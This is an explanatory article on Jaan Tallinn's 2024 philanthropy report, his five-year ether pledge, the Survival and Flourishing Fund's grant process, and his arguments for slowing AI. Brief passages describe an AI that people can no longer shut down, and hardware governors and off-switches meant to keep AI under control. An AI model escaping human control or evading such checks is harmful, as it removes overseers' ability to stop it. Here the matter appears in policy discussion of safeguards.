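# Jaan Tallinn's 2024 giving report and his funding of AI governance

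## The five-year pledge and what the 2024 report says

Jaan Tallinn (born 1972) is an Estonian programmer and investor, and one of the largest individual funders of work on the risks of artificial intelligence. In April 2025 he reported that his donations had funded $51 million of grants during 2024, the last year of a five-year pledge. His money supports technical research and AI governance, which is work on the laws, standards, institutions, agreements and public pressure that shape how people build and use AI. His yearly totals are easy to find, but it is harder to tell whether his giving has moved toward governance, because his yearly reports account for the money without setting out a strategy.

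Tallinn made his first fortune in software. He helped create the file-sharing program Kazaa, became a founding engineer of Skype, and sold his Skype shares when eBay bought the company in 2005. He then invested in technology start-ups, including DeepMind, the London AI company that Google later acquired. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, traces Tallinn's fear of superhuman AI to his experience as an early investor in DeepMind. The writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued early on that such systems could escape human control, also shaped his views.

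He also helped found two of the field's main institutions. In 2012 he set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge with philosopher Huw Price and astronomer Martin Rees, to study threats that could end humanity. In 2014 he and four others, including physicist Max Tegmark, started the Future of Life Institute, which lobbies the United States government, the European Union and the United Nations about such threats. SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023), his biography for an AI conference in Singapore, also lists him as a board member of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and a former member of the European Commission's expert group on AI.

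According to International Business Times' *Control AI Or Risk 'Extinction In The Next Few Years'* (2026), Tallinn told the BBC in an interview clip released on December 5, 2026 that he expects "human extinction in a few years" if governments do not regulate AI. He also called for a moratorium on developing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day.

### The pledge

In 2020 Tallinn announced "a concrete commitment for 2020-2024" in *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI risk. Each year he would fund "endpoint grants", his term for grants that reach the organisation doing the work, worth at least 20,000 ether at that year's lowest price. Ether (ETH) is the cryptocurrency of the Ethereum network. By Tallinn's figures its lowest price in 2024 was $2,100, so his commitment for that year was 20,000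 × $2,100 = $42 million.

Ether was a natural unit for Tallinn's pledge. He told Kahn in 2020 that he kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency, and that converting it to cash before giving it away would have incurred capital gains tax and left less to give. The value of a pledge in ether rose and fell with his wealth, and it could fall sharply. In January 2018 he gave Faculty AI, a London company, 350 ether worth about $434,000, or about $1,240 a coin. Ether began 2020 at $129.96, according to Saxo's *A 2020 ETH walkthrough* (2021), and at that price the same 350 coins would have been worth about $45,000.

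Using the year's lowest price protects the donor against this. If Tallinn had instead promised the January 1 value of 20,000 ether, and the price had halved before he gave anything, he would have needed 40,000 coins to keep his word. Under his rule, 20,000 coins were enough whichever day he sold or donated them, and on most days fewer would do. At a price of $3,000, for example, 14,000 coins would cover the $42 million.

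The formula had drawbacks for recipients. Within a year, the minimum pledge could only fall, because each new low in the price reduced it and no later rally restored it. A price rise helped recipients only if it lasted long enough to raise the next year's low, and nobody could know the exact minimum until the year ended. But the pledge gave them a public figure against which anyone could check Tallinn's giving, which is more than most large donors offer. The formula set only the amount, so Tallinn could have met the pledge in full without giving any money to AI governance.

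### Five years of giving

He beat the floor every year.

| Year | Lowest ether price | Commitment | Endpoint grants | Grants ÷ commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | not stated | about $2.1M (implied) | $4.3M | about 2 |
| 2021 | $718.11 | $14.4M | $22M | 1.53 |
| 2022 | $993.64 | $19.9M | $23M ($22.9M after administration) | 1.16 |
| 2023 | $1,190.03 | $23.8M | $44M ($43.2M without software and administration) | 1.85 |
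| 2024 | $2,100.00 | $42M | $51M (plus $2.0M of overhead and software) | 1.21 |

The first row is partly reconstructed, because *Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview* gives no dollar figure for the commitment and says only that he beat it "by about 2x". That implies a floor of roughly $2.1 million and a lowest price near $107. The year's low cannot have been above the opening price of $129.96 given by Saxo, so the floor was at most $2.6 million (20,000 ether at that price) and he gave at least 1.65 times what he owed. The 2022 figures are from *Jaan Tallinn's 2022 Philanthropy Overview*. Over the five years he funded about $144 million of grants against a combined floor of about $102 million.

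Between 2023 and 2024, Tallinn's commitment rose by about 76% because ether's yearly low nearly doubled. His giving rose by about 16%, so the ratio of giving to commitment fell from 1.85 to 1.21. The figures do not support reading this as a loss of enthusiasm. His 2023 total of $44 million would have met the 2024 minimum of $42 million, and he gave $7 million more than in 2023. The 2024 ratio was also slightly higher than the 2022 ratio of 1.16. The unusual year was 2023, when he gave $20 million more than the minimum.

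The 16% increase also compares slightly different totals, because his $44 million for 2023 includes software development and administration, while his $51 million for 2024 does not. Grants alone rose 18%, from $43.2 million to $51 million. With those other costs included in both years, the total rose 20%, from $44 million to $53 million.

In a note in his 2021 report, he had worried about the opposite problem, that the floor would be too high to meet through his usual channel. Most of his 2020 grants had gone through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a "virtual fund" that evaluates applications and recommends grants to donors. He wrote that SFF's process alone could not handle the amount if the price of ether held. He had another "substantial charitable project" under way outside the 2021 numbers, which he might report retroactively. The price instead fell far below its late-2021 levels,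 though its 2022 low was still higher than its 2021 low, and he passed the 2022 floor by about $3 million. He does not mention the project again in his three later reports.

### What counts as an endpoint grant

Counting money only at its "endpoint" avoids counting it twice or before it has paid for any work. If a donor gives $1 million to a fund, and the fund passes it to a laboratory, adding up both transfers would give $2 million, although the laboratory has only $1 million to spend. If the fund holds on to the money, it does not count yet.

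In some cases the endpoint of a grant is clear. In 2024 SFF recommended $538,000 for the AI Objectives Institute, with another nonprofit, the Goodly Institute, as the legal recipient. Small nonprofits often use this kind of arrangement, in which an established charity receives money on behalf of a project without its own legal status. The charity does not choose where the money goes, so the project is the endpoint.

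Tallinn has not strictly excluded grants to organisations that make their own grants from his totals. In his report for 2021, published in April 2022, he noted that his $22 million included $1.9 million to such organisations, including the Long-Term Future Fund and the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, and that some of it probably should not have been counted. He added that this did not matter because he was far enough above his commitment. Without the entire $1.9 million, he would still have funded $20.1 million, 1.4 times the minimum he had pledged.

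The 2024 report has no such note, although that year's recommended grants include the same kind of recipient. Among them are $530,000 for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which exists to make grants to other people's projects, and $522,000 for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds. Manifund, a platform on which individual grantmakers and donors choose projects to back, is also on the list. Longview is hard to classify because general support may pay its advisers' salaries, in which case Longview is the organisation doing the work, or may free up other money for grants.

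None of this threatens the pledge. The first two grants total just over $1 million, about 2% of the $51 million, and Tallinn would miss his pledged minimum only if more than $9 million fell outside the definition. The issue matters more to anyone sorting his giving by subject. A grant to a think tank that drafts AI legislation is clearly governance money, but a grant to a fund that picks its projects later has no settled subject when Tallinn makes it.

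His phrasing has changed in a way that may reflect this. For his 2020, 2021 and 2022 totals, he wrote that he "made" endpoint grants. For the 2023 and 2024 totals, he wrote that his donations "funded" them, which fits a count of the money that reaches the final recipients, whoever makes the last payment. He did not explain the change, and it may be only a change of wording, since he still wrote in the 2024 post that he had "made" his grants of early 2025.

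### The 2024 post

Tallinn published the $51 million figure in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, a LessWrong post of a few sentences, on April 23, 2025. After comparing the figure with the $42 million floor, he noted that the five-year pledge was complete, "but of course my philanthropy continues". He had already made over $4 million of endpoint grants in the first quarter of 2025 and had pledged at least $10 million to SFF's 2025 grant round. The $4 million excluded 2024 grants that were slow to pay out. He therefore appears to count a grant in the year of the decision rather than the year of payment, so some of the $51 million probably reached its recipients in 2025.

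In his 2024 report, Tallinn announced no change of priorities, named no recipients, and did not mention AI. The total he reported does not show a turn toward AI governance, so the case for one has to rest on his other statements and on the individual grants.

The total also does not separate AI from his other interests. A reader commenting on the 2020 report asked about Tallinn's earlier support for the Longevity Research Institute, which works on ageing. Tallinn replied that he had always thought extending human life less important than extending the life of civilisation, but that he was happy to fund both, since they hardly compete for talent.

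Jaan Tallinn revealed more of his thinking in the replies under his 2024 post than in the post itself. One reader asked whether he had an endgame for his giving, in light of how soon he expects transformative AI. If money may lose its value within a few years, because machines have taken over the economy or everyone is dead, there is a strong case for spending it now. Tallinn answered that he had "no plan". He said that his timelines were quite uncertain, and that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it wouldn't be obvious to him what to spend it on.

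Another reader linked to an essay on why Europeans give less to charity than Americans, and asked why a European donor spent so much in the United States. Tallinn attributed this to the options available, in both his investments and his philanthropy, and to some path-dependency. When he first became interested in AI safety, almost everyone who knew anything about it lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, and a few others were at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, so those were the people he came to work with. The same locations may not suit governance work, where the relevant people are in capitals, but he did not address this.

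In both answers, Tallinn described a shortage of good things to fund. Applicants see a shortage of money, which he acknowledged in a later comment on SFF's matching pledges. These pay out in proportion to what a recipient raises elsewhere, and he said he wanted applicants to seek other donors because SFF funds were "getting ridiculously contested". The two remarks are compatible if he thinks the best applications already get funded and the next best are worth much less, but he has not said so.

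### After the pledge

Tallinn appears not to have published a 2025 report or a successor to the pledge by early December 2026. As of February 2026, his list of LessWrong posts ended with the 2024 report. That is weak evidence, since he published all five earlier reports between late April and late May. The lack of a report since then is stronger evidence, though he may have published figures elsewhere.

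Tallinn continued giving in 2025, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) ran a round with him as the funder and twelve outside assessors, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. In May 2026, Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* put the money he had helped direct through SFF at about $150 million, across more than 300 projects. Subtracting the pledge's $144 million from that figure would not show how much he has given since 2024, because the $150 million covers SFF alone, while the pledge total counts grants through every channel.

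The fortune behind the grants has changed most. *Jaan Tallinnal on potentsiaal jõuda maailma 100 rikkaima sekka. 2027. aastal*, an article in the Estonian business daily Äripäev, valued his assets at more than €10 billion and attributed most of his wealth to Anthropic, the AI company whose first large funding round he led in 2021. Forbes put his fortune above $20 billion in November 2026, after Anthropic's stock-market listing. A year of giving like 2024 would be about a quarter of one percent of that sum, and a new pledge in ether would no longer track his wealth as the old one did.

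## Where the 2024 money went

Tallinn reported giving $51 million in 2024, and the public can trace about $39.2 million of that year's grants to his money. All of these grants are listed on the website of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants but leaves the decision to the donor. SFF began in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity Tallinn funded.

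Tallinn can depart from SFF's recommendations. Some recommended grants may fall through because they take too long to arrange, and he may fund projects that the assessors passed over. The assessors use his published priorities as a guide but sometimes back work outside them. A grant on the list is therefore weaker evidence of what Tallinn wanted than a grant he chose alone would be.

### How the S-Process works

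The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls its method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". In the second half of 2024, twelve assessors, called "Recommenders", used it to advise Tallinn in the year's main round. The *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists six on a Main Track, three on a Fairness Track and three on a Freedom Track. The steps below follow *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024) by Zvi Mowshowitz, a Freedom Track Recommender who blogs mostly about AI.

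1. An organisation applies. SFF shows the application to a group of "speculation granters", who can send it some money straight away.
2. An application that attracts at least $10,000 this way goes to the recommenders. They may consider others but do not have to.
3. Each recommender estimates how much good the next dollar would do for each applicant at every level of funding. This is a marginal utility function, and it normally falls as the applicant gets more, because the most useful spending comes first. The recommenders compare notes in three or four three-hour meetings and revise their estimates.
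4. Tallinn makes the same kind of estimate about the recommenders. He judges how much it is worth to let each of them direct another dollar, and this settles their budgets.
5. The recommenders take turns. On each turn the software gives $1,000 of a recommender's budget to the application that he or she now values most, counting what everyone has given it so far. This continues until the budgets run out.
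6. Tallinn can adjust the results. SFF then subtracts any speculation grant from the recommended amount, but if the speculation grant was the larger of the two, the applicant keeps it and gets nothing more.

The last rule made a large difference to a few applicants. The Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab at the Australian National University already had a speculation grant of $480,000, but the recommenders would have given it $32,000. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute had a speculation grant of $260,000, and the recommenders would have given it $53,000. These two differences make up about three quarters of the $0.85 million by which speculation grants exceeded the recommenders' figures.

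### A worked example

Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, are considering two applicants, a think tank and a laboratory. To keep the example short, each turn is worth $100,000. The table gives the value each recommender puts on the next $100,000 for each applicant. Ben thinks the laboratory is worthless.

| Applicant already has | Ana: think tank | Ana: laboratory | Ben: think tank | Ben: laboratory |
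|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| $100,000 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| $200,000 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| $300,000 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Tallinn gives Ana and Ben $200,000 each to direct. Ana first gives $100,000 to the think tank, because a grant there is worth 10 to her and a grant to the laboratory is worth 5. Ben also gives $100,000 to the think tank, where a second grant is still worth 5 to him. On Ana's second turn, the think tank has $200,000 and another grant to it is worth only 4 to her, so she gives to the laboratory, which is still worth 5. Ben gives his last $100,000 to the think tank, which ends with $300,000, while the laboratory ends with $100,000.

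The laboratory received funding although half the panel thought it worthless. It would have received nothing if Tallinn had let Ben allocate the whole $400,000. The same would have happened if both budgets had been half as large, because Ana would have had only one turn.

Tallinn wrote that in the S-Process "there is no hard cutoff", in reply to a commenter who had pointed out that SFF's evaluators sometimes could not make grants they wanted to make. He meant that an applicant's grant grows from zero in steps of $1,000 as the budget grows. In ordinary grantmaking, a panel approves or refuses whole projects, and a good project can fall just below the line. Applicants in the S-Process can still end up with nothing, but they may be only one step behind the smallest winners.

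The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) presents a simulation that used the same estimates to distribute an additional $5 million and $10 million. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers and had received $639,000, would have gained another $220,000 with the smaller sum and $440,000 with the larger. The Sentience Institute, which received nothing in the actual round, would have gained $30,000 with the larger sum. SFF left out very small amounts, so the simulation understates how many applicants were close to getting more.

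SFF designed the process to favour applications that at least one recommender is excited about. Two recommenders publicly disowned the $119,000 grant to the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own rules, but the recommendation stood, funded entirely by the Freedom Track. Most of the money from the two extra tracks went to applicants for whom the Main Track recommended nothing. These applicants, among them Brown University's AI Governance Lab ($326,000), received about 93% of the Fairness Track's $2.26 million and about 55% of the Freedom Track's $3.29 million. Some Main Track recommenders may have held back because others were already funding these applicants, but this is unlikely to explain most of the difference. The Main Track accounted for $11.78 million, and the remaining $1.69 million was allocated using a simulated recommender that averaged all twelve recommenders'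 estimates.

### How well the recommenders could judge

Mowshowitz thought the applicants were much better than in 2021, when he had last served, but that he had far too little time to assess them. He had well over 100 charities to evaluate, and roughly $1 million depended on his decisions alone. For most of them, he read the application once and looked at a few linked documents. Some got a phone call of 30 to 60 minutes. He was most confident when he had a signal that was hard to fake, such as excellent work he could check or someone he trusted vouching for the project. He asked himself whether this favours insiders over outsiders and answered "Oh, hell yes", adding that he had tried to correct for it but probably not enough.

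His account also shows why grant size is a poor measure of a group's quality. He admired METR, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, but he expected it to find funding elsewhere and preferred to keep his budget for groups that could not. METR received $204,000 in the round, including $2,000 from the Freedom Track.

Mowshowitz had a personal stake in SFF's funding. The Initiative Committee, SFF's other channel, recommended an unconditional gift of $200,000 to him in 2024, though SFF's list does not show whether this came before or after his work on the round. His organisation, Balsa, which campaigns against an American shipping law, received $33,000 in the main round, all from the Freedom Track. SFF publishes results by track, so outsiders cannot tell whether he or one of his two colleagues directed that money. The Freedom Track also supplied all $38,000 for a project on AI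 and psychological manipulation. Mowshowitz (2024) wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post* that he was excited to help fund it, and called its leader "Neil Watson", apparently a slip for Nell Watson, who sat on the same track.

Another recommender, whose round may not have been the 2024 one, criticized the process more harshly but rated its results more highly. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, this recommender called the experience slow and bad for both applicants and recommenders, but guessed that the grants achieved over half of what a better system could with the same money. Neither account tracks what the grants accomplished, so both are much weaker evidence of whether SFF chose well than of how carefully it chose.

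### The Initiative Committee

The Initiative Committee takes no applications, but anyone can send suggestions to an address that includes the word "unresponsive". Its members approach people and projects they would like to fund, offering general support or proposing an idea of their own. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* page, Tallinn and two SFF advisers, Andrew Critch and Eric Rogstad, take part in the committee's discussions, and two to five anonymous voters approve or reject each grant.

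Tallinn and Critch wrote the committee's priorities, and Tallinn takes part in its discussions from the start. The committee's grants probably reflect his own preferences better than grants from the main round, where he mostly chooses whom to trust.

### The largest recipients

| Channel | Grants with Tallinn's money | Total | Median grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main round | 80 | $19.86M | $164,500 |
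| Initiative Committee | 28 | $16.61M | $400,000 |
| FlexHEG round | 4 | $2.70M | $614,500 |
| All | 112 | $39.17M | |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributed well over the $5 million to $15 million it had expected to give in the main round. The committee made about a third as many grants but gave almost as much money. Outside the FlexHEG round, which paid for work on chips, nine recipients on SFF's list got $1 million or more.

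| Recipient | What it does | Main round | Initiative Committee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund | Research, training and advocacy on AI risk | $2,767,000 | $2,300,000 | $5,067,000 |
| Mila | AI research institute in Montreal | – | $4,000,000 | $4,000,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Runs LessWrong and a conference venue | $513,500 | $1,920,000 | $2,433,500 |
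| Longview Philanthropy | Advises wealthy donors | $522,000 | $700,000 | $1,222,000 |
| HitRecord | Media company with an AI safety project | – | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | British think tank on extreme risks | $1,083,000 | – | $1,083,000 |
| Safe AI Forum | Runs dialogues between scientists from different countries | $580,000 | $500,000 | $1,080,000 |
| Signal Foundation | Supports the Signal messaging app | – | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
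| Collective Intelligence Project | Works on giving the public a say in AI | – | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund, a separate body for political work, received about an eighth of the listed money. One of the committee's grants gave the center $300,000 for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that controls exports of advanced chips. Tallinn's 2023 biography named him as a member of the center's board, so he may have helped govern his largest recipient. The six Main Track recommenders also supported it, accounting for $2.56 million of the total.

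The largest grant, $4 million, went to Mila, the institute that computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, for a programme called Safe AI for Humanity. It was almost a quarter of the committee's money. Lightcone runs the forum where Tallinn publishes his yearly reports. Mowshowitz put the cost of Lightcone's work at about $3 million a year, and wrote that Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder, was unwilling to support it.

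Some of the money had little to do with AI. Besides funding Signal, the committee gave $300,000 to Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems. The main round included grants for preventing engineered pandemics and for feeding people after a global catastrophe.

### FlexHEGs

A FlexHEG, or flexible hardware-enabled governor (SFF also uses "guarantee"), is a device built into or around AI chips that could enforce agreed rules on their use. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), hosted on Bengio's website, argues that governments can impose safety rules on AI only if they can be sure that nobody can break them. Rival states are unlikely to trust each other's assurances, and they may refuse inspectors or a central register of chips. A FlexHEG would instead check compliance inside the chip.

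The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Application Announcement* (2024) describes a device that could enforce rules on how a chip is used. A secure processor would hold the current rules, and a lock on the main chip would force every instruction through that processor first. The rules might cap the computing power used to train a model, require a licence for large computations, or require standard safety tests during training. A computation that broke them would not run. The parties to an agreement could jointly change the rules by sending a cryptographically secured update, without replacing the hardware. Sensors would detect physical tampering and disable the chip, and no data could leave it without the owner's approval. The devices would go only on powerful chips in data centres.

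SFF accepted that a determined state might still break into some chips. It argued that if attacks were expensive and often failed, they would be hard to carry out on the tens of thousands of chips needed to train a frontier model. SFF hoped future engineering would make attacks this difficult, and it invited applicants to challenge its assumptions. It wanted compelling prototypes within 12 months and was willing to pay extra for speed.

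The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) reports that Tallinn's $2.70 million all went to companies. Earendil received $1,229,000 for two projects, one on layers of security and one on standards. Amodo Design received $1,094,000, and TamperSec received $376,000. The Future of Life Institute added $1 million for universities and nonprofits, and the entrepreneur Blake Borgeson spread $0.4 million across all the projects.

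The Initiative Committee separately recommended $500,000 for Saturn Data, $200,000 for Lightcone and two grants of $100,000 for Jacob Lagerros, all to build FlexHEG prototypes. These grants bring Tallinn's FlexHEG funding for 2024 to $3.6 million, about 9% of his listed grants.

### The money that is not on the list

The $39.2 million on SFF's list is about 77% of the $51 million in Tallinn's report. He also gives through other channels, and has written that SFF's page leaves out "about half of my philanthropy". His other giving explains why the totals differ, but the difference is $11.8 million, only about 23% of the $51 million.

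Tallinn's "about half" was probably a loose estimate, or it covered several years or gifts other than endpoint grants. The commenter he was answering had counted $16 million of SFF grants for 2022, about 70% of what Tallinn reported for that year. Timing is a less likely explanation for the difference. When SFF announced the main round, $15.02 million of the recommended money had not yet been paid. If Tallinn had counted that sum in 2025, only $24.1 million of the list would belong to 2024, close to half of his total. But he appears to count grants in the year of the decision, not the year of payment.

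The $11.8 million is approximate. It is too low if some of the recommended grants fell through, and too high if late payments from SFF's 2023 rounds counted toward 2024. Tallinn's report names no recipients, so the public cannot check either possibility or see who received the unlisted money. SFF also does not publish the changes Tallinn made to the recommenders' results or the names of the committee's voters. All 80 grants in the main round were for general support, which recipients can spend on any part of their work. Sorting his 2024 giving by subject therefore means leaving out almost a quarter of it and classifying much of the rest by what each organisation usually does.

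## Tallinn's case for slowing AI, and the objections

Tallinn has said much more about AI policy in interviews and comment threads than in his yearly reports. In 2019 he wanted governments to be ready to regulate AI, and by 2026 he wanted them to halt development of the most advanced AI. Critics often first point to his early investment in Anthropic, now one of the companies leading that development.

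### What he has said since 2019

In a 2019 Palladium interview, *'We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power'*, Tallinn said that algorithms are very hard to regulate, but large concentrations of computing power are hard to hide because satellites can spot them. He thought governments should prepare for the possibility that they might one day control computing power as they control nuclear materials, but added, "I'm not saying that we should regulate it right now." His median estimate for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human abilities, was in the 2040s.

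In March 2023 Tallinn signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which he had co-founded. It asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the pause never happened. Tallinn told the podcast Manifold in late April 2026 that the institute had set a six-month limit partly to make it obvious that no pause was feasible without government intervention. In May 2023 he also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

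Tallinn posted the report on his 2023 giving on May 20, 2024, and stated his priorities most plainly in the comments under it. A reader had suggested that people moving into policy work should read more fiction about rational thinking. Tallinn replied, without mentioning his grants, that the top priority should be to "(quickly!) slow down the extinction race", and that success would leave time for more deliberate projects such as the reader's.

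In October 2025 he signed another Future of Life Institute statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The pause proposed in 2023 would have expired after six months, whereas the prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The burden of proof would therefore fall on the developers. On the BBC in December 2026, he similarly called for a moratorium on frontier models.

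In spring 2024 Tallinn told Manifold that he was moving from "just supporting AI safety research", which he had done for more than a decade, to "more direct action". By this he meant finding and funding competent groups, which included both governance work, such as laws for frontier AI, and technical work, such as mathematical proofs that a system is safe. He also counted his seat on a United Nations advisory body as direct action. By 2026 he was less hopeful about lobbying. He said that trying to shape regulation by talking to legislators had made little progress with the current US administration, and that he was now trying to build popular demand for rules, which would make it easier for politicians to act.

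In 2019, Tallinn told Palladium that if general AI was ten years away, it was "pretty much hopeless" to try to get governments up to speed. That remark is hard to reconcile with his case for slowing AI. He now thinks general AI is probably years away, not decades, yet much of his work consists of talking to politicians. Perhaps ChatGPT changed his mind, since he said in 2024 that it had made politicians who understood the problem much easier to find. A slowdown would also give governments the time he thought they lacked. These explanations are inferences, though, and he did not offer them in either Manifold interview.

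### The argument

Put together from his interviews, Tallinn's case has four premises.

1. An AI that no longer needs people, because it can maintain and improve itself, would probably be a disaster for them.
2. Competition pushes AI companies toward building one.
3. A company that slows down alone drops out of the race without slowing it.
4. Other ways of reducing the danger need time that the race does not allow, and some of them speed it up.

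If all four claims are true, somebody with power over all the companies has to slow the companies down before anything else can work. In practice, that means governments acting together.

The first premise does not require machines to become conscious or to hate anyone. In the 2026 Manifold interview, Tallinn asked listeners to imagine an AI company that automates one job after another, including the chief executive's, and goes on developing AI without any people. As more of the economy serves AI, data centres outbid farms for land. By then people can no longer shut the AI down, just as they could not shut down COVID. He offered this as an illustration and distrusts detailed scenarios, because each added detail makes a story less likely. He also avoids giving a probability of catastrophe, though he guessed that it would be about 80% if he stopped working on AI risk. Because that estimate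 assumes a world without his efforts, it is unclear how anyone else should use it.

For the second premise, he pointed to the pressure on companies to release each model quickly, since releases bring in the revenue and investment that fund the next model. Companies also use their models to write code and design chips for later models, which speeds up further progress.

Some history supports the third premise. According to Tallinn, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind once planned to build a comfortable lead and then use it to work on safety. The plan stopped working when OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI appeared, because none of them was far behind. Tallinn himself gave a counterexample, Anthropic's 2026 decision to delay the release of its Mythos model. He called this the first serious sign that companies might restrain themselves and hoped it would ease the pressure on the others. It is weaker evidence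 than he suggested, since a company can hold back one model while training the next. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since written an essay in favour of pacing AI development. According to the summary in the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, he wants an agreement with China that includes a speed limit on using AI to automate AI development. He would have less need of such an agreement if he believed he could slow the race alone.

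The fourth premise explains why Tallinn, who long funded safety research, now ranks it below slowing AI. In 2024 he called such research a "double-edged sword", because a better understanding of a model also helps developers make it cheaper or more capable. This is an example of what he calls sign uncertainty. He said in 2026 that one can be fairly sure of having an effect but much less sure whether it does more good than harm. Scale is another reason. He put spending on AI infrastructure at roughly $1 trillion a year and spending on safety at under $1 billion.

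Even if all four premises are true, a slowdown may not be achievable. Tallinn described the US government as the most powerful player but "deeply conflicted", because so much of its economic advantage comes from AI companies. He said that China's government makes reasonable statements but that he cannot tell what lies behind them, and that the rest of the world is "asleep at the wheel". He saw reason for hope because governments have limited dangerous technologies before, such as human cloning and nuclear weapons, though he conceded that some of these cases were easier.

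His third premise implies that a slowdown could also do more harm than good. If only the more careful countries slowed down, the less careful ones would take the lead. He therefore insists on international coordination, which is the part of his proposal he can influence least.

### Six proposals

Tallinn lists his philanthropic priorities on his website, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund still offered them to applicants as guidance in its 2026 round. In the spring 2024 Manifold interview, he described the six proposals then on the list. He gave most of them only a sentence or two, so the last column of the table is largely inferred from what each proposal would need to work.

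| Proposal | What it would require | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre certification | Developers train frontier AI only in data centres with certified safety properties, ideally including limits built into the hardware | Data centre operators and frontier developers |
| Speed limits | A cap on how fast AI systems run | Companies that run the models, and perhaps chip makers |
| Liability laws | Responsibility for harm passes back to whoever can most easily fix the cause | Mostly developers, sometimes the businesses that use their models |
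| Labelling requirements | Nobody can mistake AI output for human work | Developers and people who publish AI output |
| Veto committees | A body with the power to block risky development | Frontier developers |
| Global off-switches | A way to shut AI hardware down if things go badly wrong | Chip makers and everyone who owns the chips |

Tallinn's speed limits concern how fast AI thinks. He said that AI could run a million times faster than people, who might be like plants by comparison. Amodei also uses the term "speed limit", but his would slow the improvement of AI rather than its operation.

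In Tallinn's more detailed account of the off-switch, a secure part of each AI chip would need a steady supply of cryptographically signed tokens and would turn off the rest of the chip if the supply stopped. Biologists can similarly make a synthetic organism depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature. The switch would stop a runaway system without anyone having to find or reach it. But whoever issued the tokens could also shut down much of the world's computing, and Tallinn did not say who that should be. The FlexHEG devices he funded later in 2024 also build control into the chip.

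Tallinn said only that veto committees were a more complicated idea about governance. The description of how they would work comes second-hand from a critic, who discussed them as bodies that would rule on matters such as upcoming training runs.

None of the six measures on Tallinn's list is a pause. Certification and vetoes could delay frontier training, and liability might make companies more careful, but labels would hardly slow anything. Tallinn described the list within weeks of writing that slowing the race came first, so even then it was an imperfect guide to what he wanted.

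### Would the proposals put pressure on companies?

The same critic, who had written a post about Anthropic's leading researchers, raised the proposals with Tallinn on LessWrong in 2025. The critic thought the proposals were too complicated, had too many loopholes and mostly lacked public legitimacy or an established means of enforcement, and so put little or no pressure on AI companies.

The critic had liked the liability proposal, but thought that industry lobbying had since made such laws harder to pass. The critic expected labels to inform the public but change little else. Veto committees, in the critic's view, would give a false sense of security, since companies and governments had already set up supposedly independent boards, trusts and institutes, and people with other aims had influenced, restructured or ignored them. The critic also thought certification, speed limits and the off-switch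 might even help the companies, which could go along with the lengthy procedures and undermine them later.

The critic suggested funding coalitions that try to stop relatively reckless companies, such as Meta, from building huge data centres and getting tax exemptions for them. Residents, environmental groups and artists already supported such campaigns. The critic also thought a citizens' assembly would be better than a committee, because the people involved could organize around its decision even if a government ignored it.

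This criticism confuses what a rule would do with how to get it adopted. A working off-switch would put enormous pressure on a company, and the main difficulty is that nobody has both the power and the will to impose one. Local campaigns have power now, but only over one site at a time. A company that loses a site can build elsewhere, and if it cannot, its rivals gain, as in Tallinn's third premise. The campaigns would do more good if they raised costs for the whole industry or got voters involved in the issue. Tallinn does welcome slower construction. In 2026 he listed the war in Iran, which had disrupted data centre plans in the Middle East, among the factors slowing the race.

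Tallinn replied that the page was over a year old and "in bad need of an update", and that he had forwarded the criticism to the people drafting one. He did not defend the list, and the proposals may have changed since. He later turned from legislators to public demand, which brought him closer to the critic, and he now wants a broader coalition of people worried about AI. But he rejects campaigning on more popular grievances in the hope of reducing extinction risk as a side effect. He thinks campaigners should say what they are actually worried about. A coalition against data centres would bring together people with many different worries, most of them not about extinction.

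Tallinn is also helping to fund a prize that depends on the companies' goodwill, because it can reward laboratories for accepting inspections but cannot force them to. In November 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's website advertised the prize, worth $5 million to $20 million, for starting inspections between frontier laboratories under independent supervision. Before a model's release, the inspectors would look for security risks such as leaks or the model getting out of its test environment. Tallinn promised at least $5 million, plus another $5 million in matching money.

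### Investing in the race

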